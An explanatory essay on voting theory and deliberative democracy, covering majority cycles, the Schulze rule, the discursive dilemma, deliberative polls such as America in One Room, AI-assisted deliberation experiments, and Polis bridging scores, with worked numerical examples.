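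The first set of 100 rankings is single-peaked, with the broad right at one end, the ban at the other and the narrow law between them. Forty people's favourites lie at one end and 35 at the other, so the two people in the middle favour the narrow law. (Ties can cause trouble when the number of people is even, but none arise here.) The rankings in the cycle are not single-peaked, whichever option is placed in the middle. Nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last, but each of these options comes last for about a third of the group.

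This escape depends on people seeing an issue along a single line, which the organiser cannot control. Someone might judge laws on assisted dying both by how much freedom they give patients and by how much they require of doctors. Barbaro and Kurella note that with several dimensions, a winner is guaranteed only if opinions are arranged around a central point with a symmetry that is very unlikely in a national election.

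Another escape is to ask for ratings. Suppose the people in the cycle grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or bad.

| Number of people | A (broad) | B (narrow) | C (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | excellent | good | bad |
| 33 | bad | excellent | acceptable |
| 32 | acceptable | bad | excellent |
| Median grade | acceptable | good | acceptable |

Ranking the options by their median grades puts B first. Such a rule cannot produce a cycle, because the grades have a fixed order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it meets all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades and the number of people is odd. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover this way of voting.

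But 67 of these people still prefer A to B. B wins only because the 35 people who rank it second call it "good", while those who rank A or C second call them "acceptable". If those 35 people are just more generous graders, B has won because of how they use words. When people's standards for the same grade can differ widely, an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again. Numerical scores need a similar assumption, because adding them up makes sense only if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's.

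A third escape is to give up independence, as the Borda count does. In an example from Barbaro and Kurella, 60% of voters rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With 100 voters, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins. If C withdraws, A beats B by 60 to 40, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

Defenders of the Borda count can reply that C supplies useful information. The 40 people who prefer B to A rank C between them, which may mean they feel strongly about the difference, while the 60 who prefer A rank B immediately after it. But this gap depends on which options are on the list, so whoever writes the list gains influence over the result. Giving up independence also gives people more opportunities to gain by misreporting their rankings, a problem the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows is hard to avoid.

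Another option is to require less than a complete ranking. One relaxation lets the rule rank A level with B and B level with C while still placing A above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group that can impose any preference its members all share and in which each member can veto any preference they oppose.

The rule could instead return several options. In the cycle, 68 of the 100 people prefer at least one of A and B to C, so those two options together satisfy a majority, though neither does alone. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) shows that some set of at most six options can always do this, however many options there are. For any option outside the set, a majority of people each prefer at least one member of the set to it, though not necessarily the same member. A set works well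 as a shortlist, but a legislature can usually pass only one law.

### The Schulze rule

Another way to resolve a cycle is to override its weakest majority. The Schulze rule, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997, extends this idea to any number of options. It chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise compares options through chains of head-to-head results.

For each pair of options X and Y, let *N*(X, Y) be the number of people who prefer X to Y. A path from X to Y is a chain of options that starts at X and ends at Y. Its strength is the smallest *N* along the way, just as a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Let *P*(X, Y) be the strength of the strongest path from X to Y:

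*P*(X, Y) = the maximum, over all paths from X to Y, of the smallest *N* on the path.

X ranks above Y if *P*(X, Y) is greater than *P*(Y, X). (This simple version assumes that everyone ranks all the options without ties.)

In the cycle, only 35 people prefer A to C directly. But 67 prefer A to B and 68 prefer B to C, so the path from A through B to C has a strength of 67. The strongest paths are:

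| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 67 | 67, through B |
| B | 65, through C | – | 68 |
| C | 65 | 65, through A | – |

A ranks above both B and C by 67 to 65, and B ranks above C by 68 to 65, so the final ranking is A, B, C. This ranking goes against the 65 people who prefer C to A, the smallest majority in the cycle.

Like the Borda count, the Schulze rule violates independence. If B had never been on the list, C would have beaten A by 65 to 35. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) proves that the rule still has several useful properties, including monotonicity and independence of clones. Monotonicity means that moving an option up in someone's ranking can't make it lose. Independence of clones means that adding near-copies of an option doesn't help or harm the position they share.

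Protection against clones matters when a language model writes the options, since it may produce several drafts that differ only in wording. In the 60–40 example, suppose C is a reworded copy of B. Under the Borda count, B wins because the model has drafted the same position twice. The Schulze rule still chooses A, which 60 people prefer to either version. Under plurality, near-copies hurt the position they share by splitting its supporters' votes.

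Schulze counts more than 200 organisations, with over four million members, that use the Schulze rule, including the Debian software project. The Habermas Machine also uses it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that the system samples 16 draft statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them and keeps the Schulze winner. It produces four statements this way. The members then rank the four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.

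Tessler and colleagues call the ranking of drafts by predicted votes a "simulated election". The system generates 64 drafts in all and eliminates 60 of them before anyone in the group sees them. The properties that Schulze proves apply to whatever rankings the rule receives, so they do not correct for wrong predictions. The rule also cannot choose a compromise that the model never drafted.

### How often cycles appear

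Cycles would be fairly common if people's rankings were random. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and one standard model treats every possible division of a large electorate among these six rankings as equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1 in 16 chance of a cycle under this model. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that when people rank options at random, cycles become more likely if all the head-to-head votes are nearly tied. If the three head-to-head results were independent coin tosses, two of the eight outcomes would be cycles.

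Real voters produce far fewer cycles. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 59 countries in which respondents rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. They found that a cycle left no Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. Across all the elections, they checked 8,099 sets of three options and found cycles in five.

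Near-ties did not make much difference to whether there was a Condorcet winner. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, 342 people preferred D66 to the conservative VVD and 327 preferred the VVD to D66. The VVD led the Green party by 376 to 368. These three parties would form a cycle if both narrow results reversed while D66 stayed ahead of the Greens. Someone who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third would push both results toward reversal, but only about 5% of respondents had that ranking. People who liked the Greens usually preferred D66, which is politically closer to the Greens, to the VVD. A cycle would also appear if the Greens overtook D66 and the other two results stayed the same, but Barbaro and Kurella tested for sampling error and found that the existence of a Condorcet winner was robust in this election.

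Preferences don't have to be perfectly single-peaked to prevent cycles. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale. Two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe the ratings in 83% of elections. In a large electorate, cycles are unlikely if relatively few people rank the middle party last.

There are some possible exceptions. Barbaro and Kurella cite earlier studies that found likely cycles in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. In *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (2016), Kurrild-Klitgaard identified a possible cycle among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker in 2015 polls of Republican voters. All three belonged to the same party, so voters' preferences among them may have depended less on the left–right scale.

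Other kinds of ranking are less likely than national elections to have an option that beats every other outright. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, 86% of the sets of rankings had such an option, but only 37% of the city rankings did. Some of the sets without one may have had ties instead of cycles. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) cites evidence that real cycles are much more common in small groups, and explains that errors in people's reported preferences can produce cycles that their true preferences would not. In a group of five, one changed answer can reverse a 3–2 majority, and in the repeated kidney studies people changed their answers on a substantial share of difficult choices.

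So a national survey on a few familiar options will probably have a Condorcet winner, and the risk of cycles is little reason to avoid pairwise majority voting. The election surveys are much weaker evidence about five people ranking statements drafted by an AI system. Those statements may differ in tone, length and emphasis as well as substance, and people may not agree on any order in which to place them.

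### Majorities that contradict one another

A consultation often asks several questions whose answers depend on one another, and majority voting can fail in such cases even if every question is a simple yes or no. Suppose everyone agrees that the law should allow help to die if and only if adults have a right to choose it and safeguards can protect patients from pressure. Three groups of equal size answer as follows.

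| Group | Adults have this right | Safeguards can work | The law should allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | yes | yes |
| Second third | yes | no | no |
| Last third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two thirds of respondents can accept each of two premises while two thirds reject the conclusion that follows from them, even though no respondent is inconsistent. This happens when only one third accept both premises. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

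A majority can accept each premise of an argument even when everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has a 2–1 majority, but all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

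The linked questions may also arise months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they vote on whether to cut other spending. If they vote against the cuts, the party may have adopted three popular policies that it cannot carry out together. A government that relies on a separate poll for each decision runs the same risk.

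List and Pettit prove that this is a general problem. They consider rules that turn people's yes-or-no judgments on linked statements into a collective set of judgments, and set three conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- It treats all people equally.
- It treats all statements in the same way, so if the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither.

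No rule that meets these conditions can always give a verdict on every statement, avoid contradictions and accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

The three groups in the table show why. Call the premises *P* and *Q*. The statements *P*, *Q* and "*P* and *Q* are not both true" each have the support of two thirds of the people. Since the rule treats people and statements equally, it has to accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because the rule must then accept their opposites, which are that *P* is false, that *Q* is false, and that both are true. The argument applies to two-thirds rules and minority rules as well as to majority voting.

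An organiser can avoid the contradiction by counting votes on only some of the statements. A conclusion-based procedure counts only the votes on the conclusion. In the example, it keeps the ban. This matches what most people want the law to be, but it leaves the group without a shared reason for its decision. A premise-based procedure counts only the votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them. In the same example, it allows help to die and gives reasons for doing so, although two thirds of the group oppose the change. In the employees' case, it would impose a sacrifice that nobody supports.

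The premise-based procedure also depends on someone deciding which statements are the premises. People may instead reason from the conclusion back to the premises. Someone who is certain that the law should not allow help to die, but who also believes in a right to choose, may conclude that safeguards cannot work. List and Pettit point out that the statements alone do not determine which should come first.

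In the assisted dying example, better evidence might resolve the dilemma, because whether safeguards work is largely a factual question. If a study persuaded everyone that they work, the second group would switch to supporting the law, raising support to two thirds. If it persuaded everyone that they don't work, nobody would support the law.

Single-peaked preferences also have a counterpart here. Suppose the people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are as consistent as that person's. The three groups in the table cannot line up this way.

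### How much support rules out a contradiction

Organisers can also avoid contradictions by publishing only statements with very high support. The central result of *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List, 2006) is that *k* statements cannot contradict one another if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people support each statement and each person's answers are consistent.

The proof is short. If more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people accept a statement, fewer than 1/*k* reject it. With *k* statements, the shares who reject each one add up to less than the whole group, so at least one person accepts all *k*. Because that person is consistent, the statements must be compatible. The same argument works for any smaller number of statements.

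Two statements therefore need more than 50% support each, three need more than 66.7%, four need more than 75% and five need more than 80%. In the assisted dying example, the three conflicting majorities each have exactly two thirds support, the most that all three could have. The limit also applies to Condorcet cycles. Nobody with a coherent ranking can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so those three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. In the cycle described above, the majorities are 67%, 68% and 65%.

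A consultation might publish every statement that at least 80% of participants accept. Since 80% is above 75%, no four of the published statements can contradict one another. Five can if each has exactly 80% support. Suppose five people consider the statements *P*, *Q*, *R*, *S* and "*P*, *Q*, *R* and *S* are not all true". If each person rejects a different statement and accepts the other four, everyone is consistent and every statement has 80% support, but the five statements cannot all be true. To rule out any contradiction among 20 statements, the organiser might need support above 95%.

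The guarantee assumes that each person's answers are consistent. Real survey answers often aren't, but requiring 80% support leaves some margin for error. If four published statements each have that support, at most 20% of participants reject each one, so at most 80% reject one or more, and at least 20% accept all four. The four can therefore contradict one another only if at least a fifth of participants gave inconsistent answers. That is possible if many people agree with whatever they read. In the 1970s experiment on the causes of crime, at least 17% would have agreed with either of two opposed statements.

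A high threshold also leaves most disputed questions unanswered, and the statements that pass may together imply others that do not. If 85% of participants accept *P* and 85% accept *Q*, as few as 70% may accept both. A consultation with an 80% threshold would then publish *P* and *Q* but could not publish the single statement "*P* and *Q*".

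## Deliberation before the count

A voting rule combines people's answers without changing them. If people answer from whichever considerations happen to come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman argue, a better rule will not improve the answers. A deliberative poll is meant to improve them before they are counted. Organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced information and time to discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988, and by mid-2025 organisers had used it about 160 times.

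### How a deliberative poll works

America in One Room, a national deliberative poll that took place near Dallas in September 2019, is a well-documented example. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. NORC recruited 526 registered voters from its randomly selected panel. It recruited a control group of 844 from the same panel.
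2. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. The 526 participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked the materials for accuracy and balance.
4. Organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators kept their own views to themselves and tried to cover the arguments on each side.
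5. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
6. Before going home, 523 participants filled in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.
7. The control group also answered again, without having seen the briefing or joined a discussion.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the weekend. Participants also rated each party on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13.07 points among participants and fell by 0.69 in the control group, so the estimated effect of the weekend is 13.07 + 0.69 = 13.76 points. For Republicans rating Democrats, the estimated effect is 14.89 points.

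A deliberative poll collects participants' answers confidentially, and the groups don't have to vote in the room or reach agreement. Members of a citizens' assembly or citizens' jury instead work towards a joint recommendation. Juries have up to two dozen members, while an assembly in British Columbia had about 160, who met over successive weekends. An assembly gives a government a proposal it can act on, but some members may go along with a recommendation they privately dislike. The confidential answers in a deliberative poll reduce the pressure to do so.

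### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin wants a democratic process to combine political equality, mass participation and deliberation. Equality means that everyone's views count the same, and deliberation means that people weigh competing arguments with good information. His trilemma is that securing any two of these three goals tends to undermine the other.

A referendum gives everyone an equal vote, but each voter is one among millions and has little reason to study the question. An open public meeting lets anybody join a serious discussion, but those who attend are usually more interested and confident than those who stay at home. A deliberative poll gives people similar chances of selection and good conditions for discussion, but it leaves almost everyone out. The United States has more than 150 million registered voters, and including them all would take nearly 300,000 weekend events the size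 of America in One Room.

The trilemma rests on how much time and money deliberation takes and how little most people gain from it, not on a mathematical proof as Arrow's theorem does. Methods that take less time or money could therefore weaken the trilemma.

### What changed in America in One Room

Fishkin and his co-authors concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and majorities of the two parties had taken opposite sides. These are the average ratings for six of them:

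| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
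| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

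The parties sometimes moved closer together by shifting in the same direction rather than towards the centre. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, but Republicans moved further in the same direction, so the gap narrowed. Support for the newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return dropped from 79% to 40%. The gap over a Green New Deal grew slightly.

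People who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some of that would happen without deliberation, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay put or move down. However, all 26 changes were still significant when compared with the control group.

Party averages can also hide a lot of individual movement. If three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8, and the first and last swap ratings, the mean and the spread stay the same. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* for asking whether deliberation increases polarisation and also whether it reshuffles who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel.

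The changes in policy views mostly did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants' scores had moved a long way back towards where they started, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when compared with the control group.

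In voting intentions just before the 2020 election, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 points, while the participants favoured him by 28.2. This gap probably overstates the effect of the weekend, because the participants may have leaned towards Biden from the start. The earlier analysis of feelings towards the other party covered 178 Democrats and only 120 Republicans among them. To adjust for such differences, the researchers built a model from the control group to predict people's votes from their initial characteristics, including their opinions of both candidates. It predicted most participants' votes well, but those with initial scores between 3 and 5 were more likely to back Biden than it predicted.

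The researchers explain this as a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, and more of them came to think their political opinions were worth hearing. Ten months later, they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The weekend may have affected people's interest in politics for longer than it affected their views about policy.

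### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports a Pennsylvania version of the event, in which 175 voters deliberated in Philadelphia in June 2025 and 502 served as controls. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%, with large rises in both parties. The share who thought ranked-choice voting was too complicated to use rose from 16% to 46%. With 175 people, the margin of error on a single percentage is up to about 7.5 points, and it is larger for figures within each party.

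In Pennsylvania, deliberation sometimes moved the parties further apart. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 29% among Republicans, so the gap grew from 32 points to 40. Support for grants for rural hospitals to hire staff rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, widening the gap from 6 points to 25.

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a national poll on proposals, taken from a Colorado law, for regulating AI systems that make decisions about people's jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the poll can detect only large differences between Colorado and the rest of the country. The Freeman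 Spogli Institute's *NextGen Roundtable* describes a related event before the 2026 midterm elections.

The cost of trained moderators helps keep these events small. Stanford has an online platform that automates much of their work. *California Considers*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on a poll of more than 700 Californians, explains that the platform encourages everyone to take part, asks them to consider both sides of each proposal and helps them write questions for the experts. In earlier experiments, participants rated an automated moderator about as highly as human ones. Those ratings show that participants were satisfied with the discussion, but people could be just as satisfied if the software had missed an important argument.

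### Whether discussion makes cycles less likely

Deliberation could help a voting rule even if people still disagreed afterwards. Majority cycles cannot occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line of options. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings rankings closer to this pattern.

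Their measure, *S*, is the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line:

*S* = *m*/*n*

where *n* is the number of people and *m* is the number who fit the best line. Take the cycle over assisted dying, in which 35 people rank the options A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and 32 rank them C, A, B. With B in the middle, the 68 people who do not rank B last fit the line. With A in the middle 67 fit, and with C in the middle 65 do. *S* is therefore 0.68, barely above two thirds, the lowest possible value when people rank three options without ties.

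List and his co-authors compared participants' rankings before and after deliberation on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. *S* rose by 0.10 on average. On seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity planning in Texas, it rose by 0.14 from an average of 0.49. On the three most prominent issues (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and an airport in New Haven), it started at 0.75 and did not rise on average.

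People did not generally come to agree on the best option. The researchers measured agreement by squaring the share of people who favoured each option and adding the squares, which gives roughly the chance that two people picked at random have the same favourite. This measure rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.05 on average. Participants may instead have learned what the choice was about. In the Texas polls, for example, they could see that coal was cheap but dirty, gas was cleaner but more expensive, and wind was cleaner and more expensive still. They could then all order the options from cheapest to most expensive while disagreeing about how much to pay for clean power.

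Alternatively, people may have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. To test this, List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. *S* rose by 0.15 in the more knowledgeable half and by 0.05 in the other half. That fits the idea that learning matters, although people who know more facts may also know more about what politicians think.

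Assisted dying is a familiar moral dispute, so it is probably more like the monarchy than electricity planning. On the three prominent issues, *S* rose by 0.08 among the more knowledgeable and fell by 0.11 among the rest. So an organiser should not count on a weekend's discussion to rule out cycles on such a question.

### AI-guided reflection before discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a few minutes with a chatbot could prepare people for discussion. The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short briefing on public broadcasting, work requirements for public health insurance, or police use of live facial recognition.

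Participants then spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to an AI chatbot, some wrote answers to reflection questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral. It asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how someone on the other side might reason. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

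A language model scored the messages on seven criteria, including how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected alone, which did not do detectably better than the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. On a sample of messages, the model's total scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.70), but its scores for respect towards the groups a policy affects hardly correlated at all (0.05).

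People can discuss an issue better without coming to agree on it. One participant strongly opposed facial recognition throughout but scored highly by weighing its uses against the loss of privacy. The groups did not have to write a common statement or reach a decision, so the experiment cannot show whether reflection would help them do either.

Opinions within groups converged during the discussion. On a seven-point scale, the distance between a group's two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had talked to the chatbot, 0.45 in those that had reflected alone and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may prepare people for deeper consensus, but these figures are weak evidence for that. The significance test for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the figure for the chatbot groups is about as precise,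 the 0.19-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. From the first survey to the last, individuals changed their positions by about the same amount in all three conditions.

### Objections to deliberative polls

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often makes people more extreme. When most members of a group lean the same way, they hear more arguments for that side, and they may also shift their views to fit in. Fishkin and his co-authors reply that deliberative polls use balanced materials to counter the one-sided arguments and confidential answers to counter the pressure to conform.

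The reflection experiment suggests that the mix of people also matters. In groups without opposing views, people's average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during discussion, while in mixed groups it barely changed. Random assignment usually produces mixed groups if the public is divided. When 60% of people hold one view and 40% the other, only about one in 750 randomly assigned groups of 13 will be entirely on one side. But when 90% share a view, a quarter of such groups will contain no one who disagrees. Organisers can use the first survey to put at least one dissenter in each group, as the researchers did where they could.

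Confident or well-educated people may also dominate a discussion. Moderators can invite quieter members to speak, and software can share out speaking time, but equal time does not guarantee equal influence. An organiser could check whether groups tend to move towards their better-educated members' initial views.

The briefing gives the organiser power too. On immigration, opinion in America in One Room mostly became more sympathetic. Perhaps the arguments for that side were better, or perhaps the materials made them look better. Comparison with the control group can't settle this, because that group saw no materials. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. California Considers had a second control group that watched the video briefing, so it could separate the video's effect from that of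 discussion. Neither comparison shows whether a different briefing would have changed the outcome of the discussion. Organisers could test this by asking rival teams to write briefings and assigning the briefings to groups at random.

Someone also has to choose the proposals. For a later poll on democratic reform, Fishkin and his colleagues asked a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the list, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. Even a politically balanced panel can leave out an option that the public would have liked.

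People chosen at random can still decline, and a weekend away is much harder for a single parent or a shift worker than a questionnaire. Payment and childcare make it easier to attend. In America in One Room, participants and controls began with similar views about people who disagreed with them, and they did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. This is some evidence that the event did not attract only unusually open-minded people. But both groups came from a panel of people who had already agreed to take surveys, so the comparison does not cover people who would never join one.

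It is unclear what authority informed opinion should have over people who have not heard the arguments. A Democrat who supports bonds for newborns might learn that most Democrats who studied the idea did not support it. This is some evidence that she would change her mind too if she studied it, but it gives her no reason to do so now, and she has not consented to let the others decide for her. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a vote open to everyone is more legitimate than a decision by a randomly selected few.

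In their follow-up study, Fishkin and colleagues argue that participants' views straight after deliberation can serve as a recommendation, even if those views later fade. That is reasonable if a government treats the recommendation as advice, but calling it the will of the people would be misleading, since the wider public never held those views and the participants had largely given them up within a year.

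British Columbia let voters make the final decision on the voting system its citizens' assembly had proposed. In a 2005 referendum, the proposal won 57.7% of the vote but needed 60% to pass. All voters could take part, but most had not spent months studying the question as the assembly's members had.

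## Algorithms that look for agreement across opposed groups

People who disagree before a weekend of discussion usually still disagree after it. An organiser can instead look for statements that opposing sides already support, and several algorithms do this using votes from thousands of people. They give each statement a bridging score, which ranks it by its support across opposed groups rather than its total support. This score is only useful if the population divides into groups, and anthropologists developed a test for that in the 1980s.

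### Testing whether a population shares one set of answers

An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious may not know the local answers or which villagers know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the villagers' responses alone. The method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that the culture has one right answer to each question, that people answer independently, and that each person knows a certain share of the answers and guesses the rest.

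Suppose person *i* knows a share *Dᵢ* of the answers and person *j* knows a share *Dⱼ*. On yes-or-no questions, the chance that they give the same answer is

*M* = *DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/2

They match whenever both know the answer, and otherwise match half the time by luck. Rearranging gives *DᵢDⱼ* = 2*M* − 1. If Ana and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 70%, the three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the share of answers she knows. So Ana knows 90% of the answers, and the same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 50% for Carla. The method then reconstructs the answers, giving Ana's responses more weight than Carla's.

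Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who took a true-or-false quiz of 40 questions. The method's estimates of each student's knowledge correlated at 0.93 with estimates from their real scores, and it recovered the right answer to every question but one. On that question, most students wrongly thought that an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*, and the method cannot distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge.

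For contested values, the useful part of this method is its check on whether people share one set of answers. If they do, a single statistical factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and everyone should be positively related to it. A common rule of thumb, which *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied to 392 respondents, is that the largest factor should be at least three times as large as the next.

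In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The largest factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%. Everyone agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis was not. When people sorted the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 respondents were negatively related to the largest one. Romney and colleagues concluded that the town had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. The other 12 respondents did not share a set of answers either.

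Both parts of the check matter when opinion is polarised. Suppose two equal camps give the same answers to half of a questionnaire and opposite answers to the rest. Two equally large factors appear, so the check correctly indicates that there is no shared set of answers. But if the camps disagree on every question, one factor explains the whole pattern, with one camp positively related to it and the other negatively. An organiser who looked only at the sizes of the factors would mistake this polarisation for consensus.

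The reconstructed answers are less suitable for contested values. They are averages that give more weight to people who agree more with the rest, as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) explains. That makes sense for local knowledge about disease, but on assisted dying it would give people less influence because they dissented. Romney and colleagues wrote that "preference" data needed other models. Researchers have since extended the theory to populations with several subcultures, each with its own consensus, as in a model by Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014). That describes what each subculture believes, but an organiser may also want to know what the subcultures have in common.

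### How Polis finds common ground

Polis, an open-source platform for online consultations, looks for common ground in five steps:

1. Participants write short statements on a topic, such as "No doctor should have to help a patient die."
2. They see one another's statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply, and they don't have to vote on everything.
3. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then finds the directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to draw a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike appear close together.
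4. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into a few groups of near neighbours.
5. The software ranks the statements by "group-informed consensus", which is Polis's bridging score.

To calculate the score, the software works out the following fraction for each group and multiplies the fractions together:

(agrees + 1)/(votes + 2)

Suppose Polis has found one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everyone has voted on statements X and Y.

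| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Total support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 110 of 150 (73%) | 91/102 × 21/52 = 0.36 |
| Y | 60 of 100 | 33 of 50 | 93 of 150 (62%) | 61/102 × 34/52 = 0.39 |

X has more support in total, but Y has the higher bridging score because most members of both groups agree with it. Multiplying the fractions lets low support in one group pull down the whole score. The added 1 and 2 keep each fraction closer to one half when few people have voted. If two out of two people agree, the fraction is 0.75, while if 100 out of 100 agree, it is 0.99.

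A high score does not guarantee cross-group agreement. If 98 of the larger group and 24 of the smaller one agreed with a statement Z, it would score 0.47 and rank above Y, although most of the smaller group did not support it. A statement that all 100 people in the larger group supported, and that nobody in the smaller one had voted on yet, would score 0.50 and rank above them all. An organiser therefore needs to look at the votes in each group as well as the ranking.

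Another bridging score is the lowest level of support in any group. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used this score, which they call "max-min agreement", in a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). It gives Y 60%, Z 48% and X 40%, so Y ranks first. It is easier to interpret than Polis's score, since a statement scoring above 50% has majority support in every group. But it ignores the level of support in every group except the least supportive one, and one small group with few votes can decide the ranking.

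### Bowling Green

In 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the area's future. According to the organisers, 7,890 residents took part, contributed 3,940 ideas and cast over a million votes. The participants selected themselves, so the results do not show what share of all residents supports an idea.

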